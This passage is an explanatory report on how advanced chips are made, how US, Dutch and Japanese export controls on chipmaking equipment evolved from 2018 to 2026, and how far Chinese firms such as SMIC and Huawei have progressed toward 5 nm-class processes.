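# Export licensing, chipmaking-equipment controls and China's progress in advanced semiconductors

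## How advanced chips are made and who supplies the machines

Governments use semiconductor export controls to limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell abroad. The United States began using them against Chinese chipmakers in 2018, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own. The aim was to keep China from making the most advanced chips, which run large AI systems and modern weapons. Chinese firms have nonetheless made 7-nanometre-class (7 nm) chips and gone on to work at 5 nm.

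People who study the controls disagree about why. Some think the controls have worked and that China would be much further along without them. Others blame the US government for granting too many licences and enforcing its rules weakly, or blame allied governments for letting their companies go on selling after American ones had to stop. Still others think the restrictions have pushed China to build its own machines faster. All of these positions depend on claims about which machines a fab (a factory that makes chips) cannot do without, who sells them, and how long they keep running without help from the firm that built them.

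### From wafer to chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin polished discs of silicon that are usually 300 mm across. The fab builds the circuits in layers. The 2025 *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, lists seven steps for each layer. First, a deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A machine called a track then coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. In the lithography step, a scanner uses ultraviolet light to project a pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist, with lenses or mirrors shrinking the image. The track bakes and develops the wafer, washing away the resist that the light has weakened. An etching tool then removes the uncovered film with reactive gas, which transfers the pattern to the material under the resist. For some layers,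 an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Finally, the fab strips off the remaining resist.

Fuller (2023), writing in the *China Leadership Monitor*, also lists furnaces, polishers that grind the wafer flat with a chemical slurry, and cleaning tools that use chemicals, water or plasma. Another category is process control, which includes inspection machines that look for defects and metrology machines that measure whether each film and line is within its limits. If a fab misses an error that ruins a wafer at layer 20, it will keep spending money on that wafer until layer 80.

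The wafer then goes through the cycle again. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres. Estimates of the number of steps vary, probably because sources define a step differently. *How microchips are made* gives hundreds, while Li (2023), also writing for ASML, gives thousands in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD figure of more than one thousand. The wafer spends months in the fab before a diamond saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies. A wafer can yield a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones.

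According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools and costs about $10 billion. Tools make up 70 to 80% of the cost of a new fab, according to the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Nearly every kind of tool is needed for every wafer, so a fab with plenty of etchers but no deposition machines can't make chips. A government that controls one hard-to-replace machine can therefore hope to hold back a whole industry. A large exception is that a fab without the best lithography machines can partly compensate with more exposures, etching and deposition, and China's progress depends on doing this.

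### Node labels and yield

The industry sorts its processes by node, a label in nanometres that used to be a measurement. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that for decades the number roughly matched both the length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both lengths by about 30%, which roughly halved the area each transistor took up (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fitted into the same space.

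In the mid-1990s the two dimensions stopped matching, but the labels kept shrinking by convention. The "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, while Intel's "22 nm" node, reached in 2011, had 26 nm gates. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology* puts the gates of "7 nm" transistors at 15 nm. The industry road map that Moore cites for "5 nm" has gates 48 nm apart and wires 36 nm apart, and no part of the chip needs to be 5 nm long.

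A smaller number still means a denser and usually better process, so the labels are useful as a rough ranking. In 2019, *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, an article in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, treated Intel's "7 nm" as roughly equal to the "5 nm" of Samsung and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads contract chipmaking. The labels also don't show how many chips a fab makes or how many of them work, so readers can't learn either from a headline that a Chinese firm has "reached 5 nm".

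Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A lower yield raises the cost of each working chip because the fab pays to process the whole wafer however many chips work. As an invented example, suppose that processing a wafer costs $10,000 and the wafer holds 60 large chips. At a yield of 80%, the fab gets 48 working chips at about $208 each. At 20%, it gets 12 at about $833 each, four times as much for the same design made with the same process and machines.

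High yield is hard to reach because small losses compound. If each of 500 steps ruins one die in a thousand, independently of the others, about 61% of the dies still work at the end (0.999^500). With 1,000 such steps, the share falls to 37%. Lengthening the process therefore adds the cost of the extra steps and of the chips they ruin. Large dies, such as AI processors, are affected most because a stray defect is more likely to land on each one.

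### EUV and DUV immersion

What a scanner can print in one exposure depends on a formula that lithographers call the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25 for dense parallel lines. The two main ways to print finer lines in a single exposure are therefore to shorten the wavelength or raise the NA.

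Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193 nm light and hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. The formula then gives a narrowest line of about 36 nm. The pitch, which is the combined width of a line and the gap next to it, is therefore 72 nm at best, and fabs achieve about 76 nm in practice.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines cut the wavelength to 13.5 nm. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into plasma that gives off the light. Almost every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. The mirrors must be so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of the Earth, its worst flaw would measure less than two centimetres, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, a former White House official's written testimony to a House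 subcommittee (McGuire, 2025). With the standard NA of 0.33, the formula allows a pitch of about 20 nm. Random defects in the resist kept the practical limit nearer 30 nm in 2019, according to the engineers who spoke to Semiconductor Engineering, and below that even EUV needs more than one exposure. ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing EUV to market, according to IAPS. No other company sells such a machine, and the Dutch government has kept it out of China since 2019.

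DUV machines still print most layers of most chips, even those whose finest layers need EUV. A DUV immersion scanner that a fab buys for ordinary 28 nm work can also print a 7 nm chip, with enough effort. Much of the later argument over what China should be able to buy concerns that overlap.

### How several exposures replace one

Multi-patterning, in its simplest form, splits a pattern too fine for the scanner to print at once across two or more masks. Suppose a design calls for parallel wires 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps, a pitch of 38 nm. An immersion scanner cannot print lines at a pitch below 76 nm, so the fab puts the odd-numbered wires on mask A and the even-numbered wires on mask B, which gives each mask a pitch of 76 nm. The fab prints mask A and etches the pattern, coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints mask B shifted sideways by 38 nm, and etches again. The two sets of wires together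 form the full pattern. With four masks, each carrying every fourth wire, the same scanner could in principle reach a pitch of 19 nm.

Each added exposure requires another mask, resist coat, bake, etch, clean and round of measurement, and it adds another chance of misalignment. Engineers call the alignment of one pattern with another "overlay". In the example, if mask B lands 4 nm too far to the right, the gaps between wires alternate between 23 and 15 nm instead of all being 19 nm, though the chip may well still work. In the four-mask version, wires and gaps are 9.5 nm wide, so the same error leaves a gap of only 5.5 nm on one side of the wire. If the neighbouring wire on that side is off by 4 nm in the other direction, the gap shrinks to 1.5 nm, which is close to a short circuit.

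Designers can leave room for such errors, but doing so makes the chip slower. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*, a GlobalFoundries manager said that designs had to allow for worst-case misalignment, and that electrical delay in the wiring had become a huge limit on performance at 7 nm.

Fabs avoid part of the overlay problem with self-aligned patterning. They print a line, deposit a film over it, etch the film away everywhere except on the line's two side walls, and then remove the line. This leaves two thin walls, and the width of the original line, rather than the alignment of a second exposure, sets the distance between them. Repeating the process produces four walls. The method relies less on the scanner and more on deposition and etching tools, which is one reason those tools matter so much to a country without EUV. Fuller notes that the market for etching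 equipment doubled as the frontier moved from 16/14 nm to 5 nm in logic chips and as memory chips gained layers.

Wires in a real circuit have to stop and start, so the fab must cut the long lines into segments, often with further exposures. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering in 2019 that double patterning at 38 nm yields only plain lines, and that anything else takes more exposures than the theoretical number. At 7 nm the critical metal layers needed three immersion exposures, compared with one using EUV. At 5 nm Lercel expected six to eight immersion exposures, which Lercel called unworkable. ASML sells EUV machines, so that judgement deserves some caution, and Chinese work at 5 nm has since tested it.

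*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip and reports that immersion tools must perform the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times each. That adds 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45%. The paper's estimate for machine time is higher, at one and a half to two times the immersion-scanner hours per wafer that TSMC needs with EUV. The figures are consistent if many of the 80 steps run on older, dry machines, which seems likely.

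A rough comparison of speeds also suggests that scanner time alone does not rule out using several immersion exposures per layer. ASML's main EUV model exposes 220 wafers an hour. Fedasiuk and Torres give 275 to 330 for the immersion machines that Chinese fabs mostly bought in 2024. At 300 an hour and three exposures per layer, an immersion scanner finishes a given layer on 100 wafers an hour, a little under half the EUV rate, and it costs much less to buy. The larger costs come from the added masks and process steps and from the lower yield those steps cause.

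TSMC's first 7 nm process, already in production in 2019, used immersion machines and multi-patterning. TSMC adopted EUV for a later version. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was therefore using a proven method when it sold 7 nm chips made without EUV in 2022. Firms that could buy EUV machines had good commercial reasons to switch to them as soon as they could.

### Who makes the machines

Five toolmakers hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much tighter controls. The committee compared the five firms' 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion with industry-wide equipment billings of $117.1 billion. The firms' revenue includes service work, so their share of machine sales alone may be somewhat lower, but the industry would still be very concentrated after any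 reasonable correction. Quartz (2026) reports that SEMI, the industry's trade association, expects spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs to grow from $133 billion in 2026 to $151 billion in 2027.

| Toolmaker | Home | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography: all EUV machines and about 90% of DUV immersion machines |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching and most other types except lithography and tracks |
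| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks, etching, deposition, cleaning |

Japan's Nikon is the only company besides ASML that makes immersion scanners, and Canon sells lithography machines for older nodes. No American company makes lithography scanners for production fabs, but American companies are strong in equipment for other steps of chipmaking. Lam leads in etching, ahead of Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, and Fuller writes that American firms have near-monopolies in particular types of etching, deposition and process-control equipment. According to Fuller, the US Commerce Department counted eleven tools that only American firms made and that every advanced fab needed. Japanese companies other than Tokyo Electron are also important suppliers, especially of materials such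 as photoresist and silicon wafers.

McGuire goes further and gives the five firms a 100% share of all metrology and inspection tools. That is too strong, because Fuller had already found Chinese vendors selling machines for simple jobs, such as checking bare wafers before processing. The claim is much closer to the truth for difficult jobs. According to Fuller, one reason newcomers struggle with these is that KLA makes its machines more precise using data from the advanced fabs that run them, while rivals without such customers lack that data.

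The national labels in the table also don't show that the machines contain parts from several countries. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long. Cymer, in California, makes light sources for ASML's scanners. According to McGuire, advanced tools from both ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on sophisticated components that only American firms make. Washington can cite those parts to claim authority over machines that Dutch and Japanese companies build and sell.

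### Spare parts and service

Chipmaking tools need maintenance throughout their working lives. Lasers lose power, pumps wear out, and the plasma that etches wafers also erodes the chamber around them. Optics and stages drift, and because the process has a margin of only a few nanometres, even a small drift reduces yield. Fabs therefore rely on the toolmakers for spare parts, software and visiting engineers. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often do this work on site in China.

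ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales. That was 26.2% more than the year before, and ASML's *Financial performance* attributes the rise mainly to the growing number of machines in the field, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to EUV machines. Unlike repairs, upgrades leave the fab with a better machine than the one it bought.

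The machines last a long time if they are maintained. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years are still in use. A scanner delivered to China before export rules tightened can therefore keep printing wafers long afterwards, and governments can then withhold only parts and service. How quickly losing these would affect a Chinese fab is disputed.

### The Chinese firms

Eight Chinese companies come up again and again in the dispute. Five design or make chips, and three build tools.

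- SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and its most advanced maker of logic chips, or processors.
- Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, is China's largest chip designer and a major customer of SMIC; the House Select Committee on the CCP says that it also directs a clandestine network of fabs and toolmakers.
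- Hua Hong is a foundry that works mostly at older nodes.
- YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) is the leading Chinese maker of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off.
- CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers and AI processors.
- NAURA sells etching and deposition tools, mainly for mature nodes when Fuller surveyed the market in 2023.
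- AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment) is best known for etching tools and also makes deposition equipment.
- SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) builds lithography machines, and for years Chinese media have announced that its 28 nm scanner was about to arrive.

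## What the US, Dutch and Japanese rules forbid and allow

American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sell to the same Chinese fabs under three different sets of rules. Each government requires a licence for certain sales of chipmaking tools to China and allows others without one, but none bans them all. The American requirements reach much further than the Dutch or Japanese ones, partly because of policy and partly because Washington has legal powers that its allies lack.

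### How a US export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the American rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company may need a licence because of what it is selling, who is buying it, or what the buyer will do with it.

Item controls start from the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each kind of machine, part, software or technology and identifies the destinations that require a licence. A licence requirement that covers every buyer in a country is a country-wide control. Ordinary goods that are not on the list, such as screws and tubing, usually ship without a licence.

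Buyer controls work through the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS can require a licence for sales to a listed buyer even when unlisted Chinese companies could buy the same goods without one. It can also limit an entry to certain goods.

Use controls apply when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the goods will serve a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which revised the rules and answered public comments on them, also requires a licence when a seller knows that a tool will make chips in China but cannot find out whether those chips are advanced. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs, because two sellers could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS agreed to put more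 names on the Entity List but warned that the list would never be complete, so sellers still have to make their own checks.

The rule on US persons controls what people and firms do, wherever the goods come from. An American engineer in Shanghai may need a licence to help a fab install a Japanese machine with no American parts. The think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, explains that Washington had traditionally used this power against weapons of mass destruction. BIS extended it in 2022, using the novel argument that helping China make advanced chips could support such weapons.

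A company that needs a licence applies to BIS with details of the goods, the buyer and the intended use. It does not need a purchase order first, and licences generally last four years, so a toolmaker can apply early and later ship as fast as it would without a control. BIS judges each application under a published licence review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review, a presumption of denial or a flat policy of denial. BIS told one commenter that an applicant can still argue for approval under a presumption of denial, but not under a policy of denial. Two fabs on the Entity List can therefore be treated quite differently, and there is a separate dispute over how BIS used its discretion.

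In 2023 BIS also adopted a more lenient review standard for cases where a foreign product outside US control does the same job as the American one. The reasoning is that a refusal would then lose an American company the sale without keeping such a machine out of China. As a result, US licensing is more lenient wherever allied controls have gaps.

### How US rules reach machines made abroad

Two further rules extend American licensing to goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories. The de minimis rule covers a product if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. For example, a $10 million etching machine built by a company in Malaysia would be covered if it contained $3 million of controlled American parts, but not if it contained $2 million. BIS can lower the threshold for particular goods, and has cut it to zero for some.

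The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers goods that companies make directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is a product of American technology. A machine can fall under the rule even if none of its parts were made in the United States. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain goods, destinations or buyers.

According to CSIS, no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR.

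### Named firms and one machine, 2018 to 2020

The first controls applied to individual companies. In 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM maker, on the Entity List, making it the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American tools. Every other Chinese fab could still buy them. McGuire writes that Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business.

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML ship EUV machines to China. The Dutch needed no new law, because EUV was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. ASML therefore needed an export licence, which the government could withhold. The refusal covered every buyer in China but left DUV immersion scanners freely available, which SMIC used to reach 7 nm.

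BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. It presumed denial only for equipment needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm and below, and reviewed other applications case by case. The restriction thus depended on a distinction between advanced and ordinary equipment that hardly exists for many tools. SMIC also had several older fabs that legitimately needed much of the same equipment.

### October 2022: from firms to a whole country

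In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that keeping "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The rules that followed in October aimed at advanced chipmaking anywhere in China, whoever did it. They defined advanced chips by three thresholds:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the surface of the silicon;
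- DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, meaning half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines;
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

McGuire's testimony gives the NAND limit as 144 layers, but the limit in BIS's text is 128. The logic threshold refers to transistor shape, which makes it harder to avoid by relabelling a process. Commenters pointed out that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and in 2023 BIS tied the term to a 2016 industry road map.

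BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the item controls into effect on 7 October and the rule on US persons on 12 October. American suppliers needed a licence to send listed tools to any Chinese buyer, or to send anything under US jurisdiction to a fab they knew was making advanced chips. According to McGuire, American toolmakers responded to the rule on US persons by stopping all on-site and remote maintenance at those fabs. BIS also required licences for goods that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking tools. In December 2022, it added YMTC, the NAND maker, to the Entity List.

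The largest gap in the original American rules was in lithography. Fuller found that their limits for DUV immersion scanners matched no machine that anyone made. Since no American company sells production scanners, even a well-drafted limit would have needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation or a claim of jurisdiction over foreign machines. Dutch and Japanese companies could also keep selling other tools to the fabs that American companies had just left.

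### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would add their own controls. None published the terms, so outsiders can only infer them from the rules that followed.

Japan's licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking tool took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government had issued its regulation in June. Both acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where a new control needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The Dutch relied on an article of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

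The new Dutch and Japanese rules listed machines but not Chinese chipmakers, and CSIS explains why listing companies would have been difficult. The EU and its members have no equivalent of the US Entity List and would have to use sanctions law against a named company. Japan has an end-user list, but it covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a chip-related counterpart to the American rule on US persons. CSIS nonetheless warns against blaming the remaining gaps on missing legal powers alone, since willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter. That seems right. Both governments can add machines to their lists when they choose to, but they would find it much harder to stop sales of ordinary tools to a particular fab.

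The Dutch rule required a licence for immersion lithography scanners with a single-machine overlay of 1.5 nm or better. Overlay is the alignment that multi-patterning depends on. In the four-mask example, where the gaps are 9.5 nm wide, neighbouring lines that each drift 1.5 nm towards one another leave a gap of 6.5 nm. If each line drifts 2.4 nm, the gap shrinks to 4.7 nm.

The 1.5 nm limit covered ASML's newer immersion models but not the NXT:1980Di, an older model that still sold well. Fuller judged that a fab could use the 1980Di for logic down to 10 nm and for DRAM at 18 nm. China could therefore keep buying large numbers of immersion scanners from the Netherlands.

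### October 2023: "designed for" and the 2.4 nm limit

BIS revised its own rules that October. It adopted the Dutch limit of 1.5 nm and added a second band up to 2.4 nm, which covered the 1980Di and the generation before it. To apply this to a Dutch company, BIS cut the US-content threshold for these scanners from 25% to zero. A scanner going to an advanced fab could now require a US license if it contained any controlled American content, such as a part from ASML's light-source factory in California.

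Other parts of the revision were looser. BIS changed many entries on the control list to cover equipment "designed for" an advanced process rather than equipment "capable of" it. For example, a company might develop a deposition tool for 28 nm chips that can also lay down the thinner films of a 7 nm chip. The company previously needed a licence to sell that tool to anyone in China, but after the change it needed one only if it knew that the tool was going to an advanced fab or one on the Entity List.

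The phrase "capable of" also covered machines used to make older chips, because many tools work across several nodes. One commenter pointed out that a control on tungsten deposition covered equipment that fabs had used for more than two decades at 90 nm and above. Another control, on depositing thin layers of cobalt, covered tools widely used for 65 nm chips, and BIS dropped it.

That same versatility is the argument against "designed for". Fuller said that the change, which brought the American wording closer to Japan's, let through equipment that could do advanced work even though its maker had not built it specifically for that. Fuller cited strong Japanese exports after July 2023, but a few months of shipments is weak evidence, especially as Chinese fabs were rushing to buy tools that year. The reasoning is stronger, because when an item control covers fewer machines, the restrictions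 depend more on whether the seller knows the true destination and whether the buyer keeps the machine there. BIS itself acknowledged concern about transfers between fabs inside China.

Three further changes matter for the later disputes:

- BIS narrowed its control on supplies for Chinese toolmakers to goods on the Commerce Control List, so ordinary screws no longer needed a licence. It refused to exempt parts for older kinds of tool, arguing that a Chinese tool industry would erode the controls on advanced chips.
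- It excluded from the rule on US persons those who work for companies based in the United States or in a group of partner countries. An American employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron could thus do what a Dutch or Japanese colleague was already free to do.
- It extended the country-wide tool controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo.

### September 2024: the Dutch take over older scanners

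Because the US claimed jurisdiction over the 1980Di, ASML needed US permission to ship certain machines from the Netherlands that Dutch law did not control. The US rule did not apply, however, if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion scanners, so ASML would now apply to The Hague for permission to export them. This tightened Dutch law, but in practice much of the change was in which government decided. The licence requirement was also far from a ban, and in November 2025 McGuire still counted certain DUV machines among the tools that the rules allowed into China.

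### December 2024: the wider FDPR and its exemption

By late 2024 the Biden administration had found that toolmakers were also selling certain equipment to fabs on the Entity List through foreign subsidiaries of American and allied companies. These sales did not need a licence, although the same sales from the United States would have. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new FDPRs to stop this.

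The first covers a list of the most specialised tools, which fabs use only for advanced chips, when shipped to any buyer in China. The second covers a much wider range of tools, including many for older nodes, when shipped to companies that BIS has marked with a Footnote 5 label on the Entity List. The law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), reports 140 additions to the Entity List that day, with nine of the new entries and seven modified ones carrying restrictions on foreign-made goods. McGuire likewise counts sixteen fabs.

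Both rules apply to a foreign-made tool if it contains even one chip made with American tools or technology. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American equipment is so common in fabs that a seller should presume any chip qualifies. Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, so practically all foreign-made tools meet this condition. BIS also set the US-content threshold at zero for tools that contain an American chip.

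BIS then exempted 33 countries, which are listed in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. They include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and most of the others are in Europe. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not among them. For the country-wide list, a company shipping from an exempt country needs no US licence unless it has a Chinese parent. A company shipping from a country with equivalent controls of its own doesn't need one either.

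Whether the rules allow a sale to the Footnote 5 fabs depends on where the seller has its headquarters and where it ships from. "Dual-purpose tools" here means machines, including the older immersion scanners, that fabs use for both advanced and mature chips.

| Seller and place of shipment | Foreign-made tools that need a US licence for a Footnote 5 fab |
|---|---|
| American company's factory in Malaysia | The full range that the rule covers |
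| Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan | The full range that the rule covers |
| South Korean company shipping from South Korea | Dual-purpose tools, unless South Korea has equivalent controls on them |
| Dutch or Japanese company's factory in Malaysia | Dual-purpose tools |
| Dutch or Japanese company shipping from home | None |

The last row covers most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell. BIS justified the exemption by saying that these governments belong to the international control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME means chipmaking equipment). They do have that authority over listed machines, as the Dutch and Japanese showed in 2023. The justification is less convincing for the Footnote 5 rule, which is meant to deny particular fabs even their ordinary tools. According to CSIS, most allies lack the legal means to copy that kind of control.

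The December rule also loosened some American controls. BIS removed seven categories of equipment, the dual-purpose tools, from the country-wide list because fabs commonly use them for older chips as well. They included certain etching and cleaning tools and the immersion scanners in the band between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. BIS judged that these categories did not justify a country-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial. The 2.4 nm limit, which BIS had introduced fourteen months earlier, now applies only to Footnote 5 fabs and to sales that the seller knows will support advanced production.

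BIS tightened the rules by adding controls on several products that help a fab get more from DUV scanners: equipment that measures overlay, software for splitting one pattern across several masks, and upgrades that raise a scanner's output. It removed some technical conditions, such as the pressure in a tool's transfer chamber, so that the licence requirement would depend on a tool's performance. Each building counts as a separate facility under the rules, so a mature fab could buy tools that an advanced one next door could not. BIS warned that if the two are physically connected so that production can run across both, the seller must now treat them as one advanced facility unless it can show otherwise.

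BIS rewrote the DRAM threshold too, because chipmakers could increase memory density without reducing the half-pitch, by arranging cells more compactly or stacking chips. The new threshold covered DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-size limit is close to the old 18-nanometre half-pitch limit, since a standard modern DRAM cell covers about six times the square of the half-pitch, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. The density limit expanded the controls more, because it covers the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. BIS also began requiring licences to send that memory itself to China.

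CXMT was still not on the Entity List after these measures, although the rule on US persons covered its advanced production. Several subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC were either missing from the list or subject to more lenient licence review policies than their parents. BIS created an exception that let suppliers provide older tools without an individual licence to one listed fab that was not making advanced chips. They had to give 45 days' notice, report the installation and confirm each year that the fab was not using the tools for advanced chips.

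### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The structure of the December 2024 rules lasted into the second Trump administration. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) amended and clarified the rules and again changed the definition of an advanced chip. The exemption for the 33 countries still appears in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, a copy of the regulations as revised to 20 February 2026.

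The main changes of 2025 concerned who could buy equipment. In August BIS withdrew, effective at the end of the year, the standing permissions that had let the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese fabs. It later replaced these with annual approvals. A rule on affiliates of listed companies and letters to toolmakers about Hua Hong also dealt with buyers. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, targets the allied exemption. The Dutch government added some measuring and inspection equipment to its control list in April 2025.

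A temporary US general licence lets toolmakers from the United States and partner countries send their component suppliers in China the less sensitive parts and technology those suppliers need. In its December 2024 rule, BIS extended the licence to 31 December 2026.

### The three countries compared

The Dutch and Japanese columns below draw largely on McGuire's testimony, which treats the two countries together, and on CSIS for the two governments' legal powers. McGuire reports that both governments keep some additional advanced tools from advanced Chinese fabs, while CSIS found no public allied controls on named Chinese chip companies. Both findings can be true if officials refuse individual licences without publishing a list of restricted buyers.

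| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools controlled country-wide | Licence for EUV, newer immersion scanners and many etching, deposition and cleaning tools for advanced chips, plus parts specially designed for them | Licence for EUV, for immersion scanners (including the 1970i and 1980i since September 2024) and for some other tools | Licence for 23 types of tool since July 2023 |
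| Sales to listed fabs | Licence for all American tools, including those for older nodes; some entries have lenient review policies | No public list of fabs; officials can refuse a licence for a controlled tool, but other tools can go | No list aimed at chipmakers; officials can refuse a licence for a controlled tool, but other tools can go |
| Servicing | US companies need a licence to support advanced fabs, and stopped doing so in 2022 | Largely unrestricted; ASML staff work on site | Largely unrestricted |
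| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Licence for listed goods; most Chinese toolmakers are also on the Entity List | Unrestricted, except parts specially designed for controlled tools | Unrestricted, except parts specially designed for controlled tools; Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of subsystems |

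## How far behind the frontier China is, and the case that the controls keep it there

SMIC now makes phone chips about as dense as those from a TSMC process from around 2020. Huawei's best AI processor has about a seventh of the peak computing power of Nvidia's B300. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships. Each comparison fairly describes how far behind China is, but quoting only one can make the controls look like a failure or a triumph. It helps to look separately at the manufacturing process, its yield and cost, the number of chips, and their performance.

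### The best process

SMIC's first known 7 nm chip, found in 2022, was a processor for mining bitcoin. Such chips are easy first products for a new process because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times. The Kirin 9000s, a full phone processor that Huawei put into its Mate 60 in 2023, was harder to make. SMIC made it on a second-generation 7 nm process called N+2, which it also used for Huawei's next two phone chips.

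*SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on TechInsights' teardown of the Mate 80, identifies the process used to make the phone's new Kirin 9030 chip as N+3, a further development of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm. TechInsights' later, more detailed *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* repeats that judgement. When the phone appeared in late 2025, some observers thought SMIC had reached 5 nm.

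*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a measured density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on SMIC's N+3, against 107.7 million on a budget phone chip from TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The basic circuit cell on N+3 is 228 nm high with gates 57 nm apart, compared with 252 nm and 63 nm on N+2, so it takes up 18% less area and density rises by about 22%. N+3 is a real advance, but Nvidia's newest AI processors use a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI.

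SMIC got this far by pushing multi-patterning harder than TSMC had to. Two of the fine wiring layers on SMIC's N+3 process have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, about the smallest that double patterning can produce with an immersion scanner. The lowest layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, so it needs quadruple patterning. On TSMC's N6, the lowest layer has a pitch of about 40 nm, and double patterning is enough.

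The 32.5 nm figure is smaller than the 36 nm on Intel's newest laptop chips, but the comparison is misleading because Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer and can leave more room between the wires on the front.

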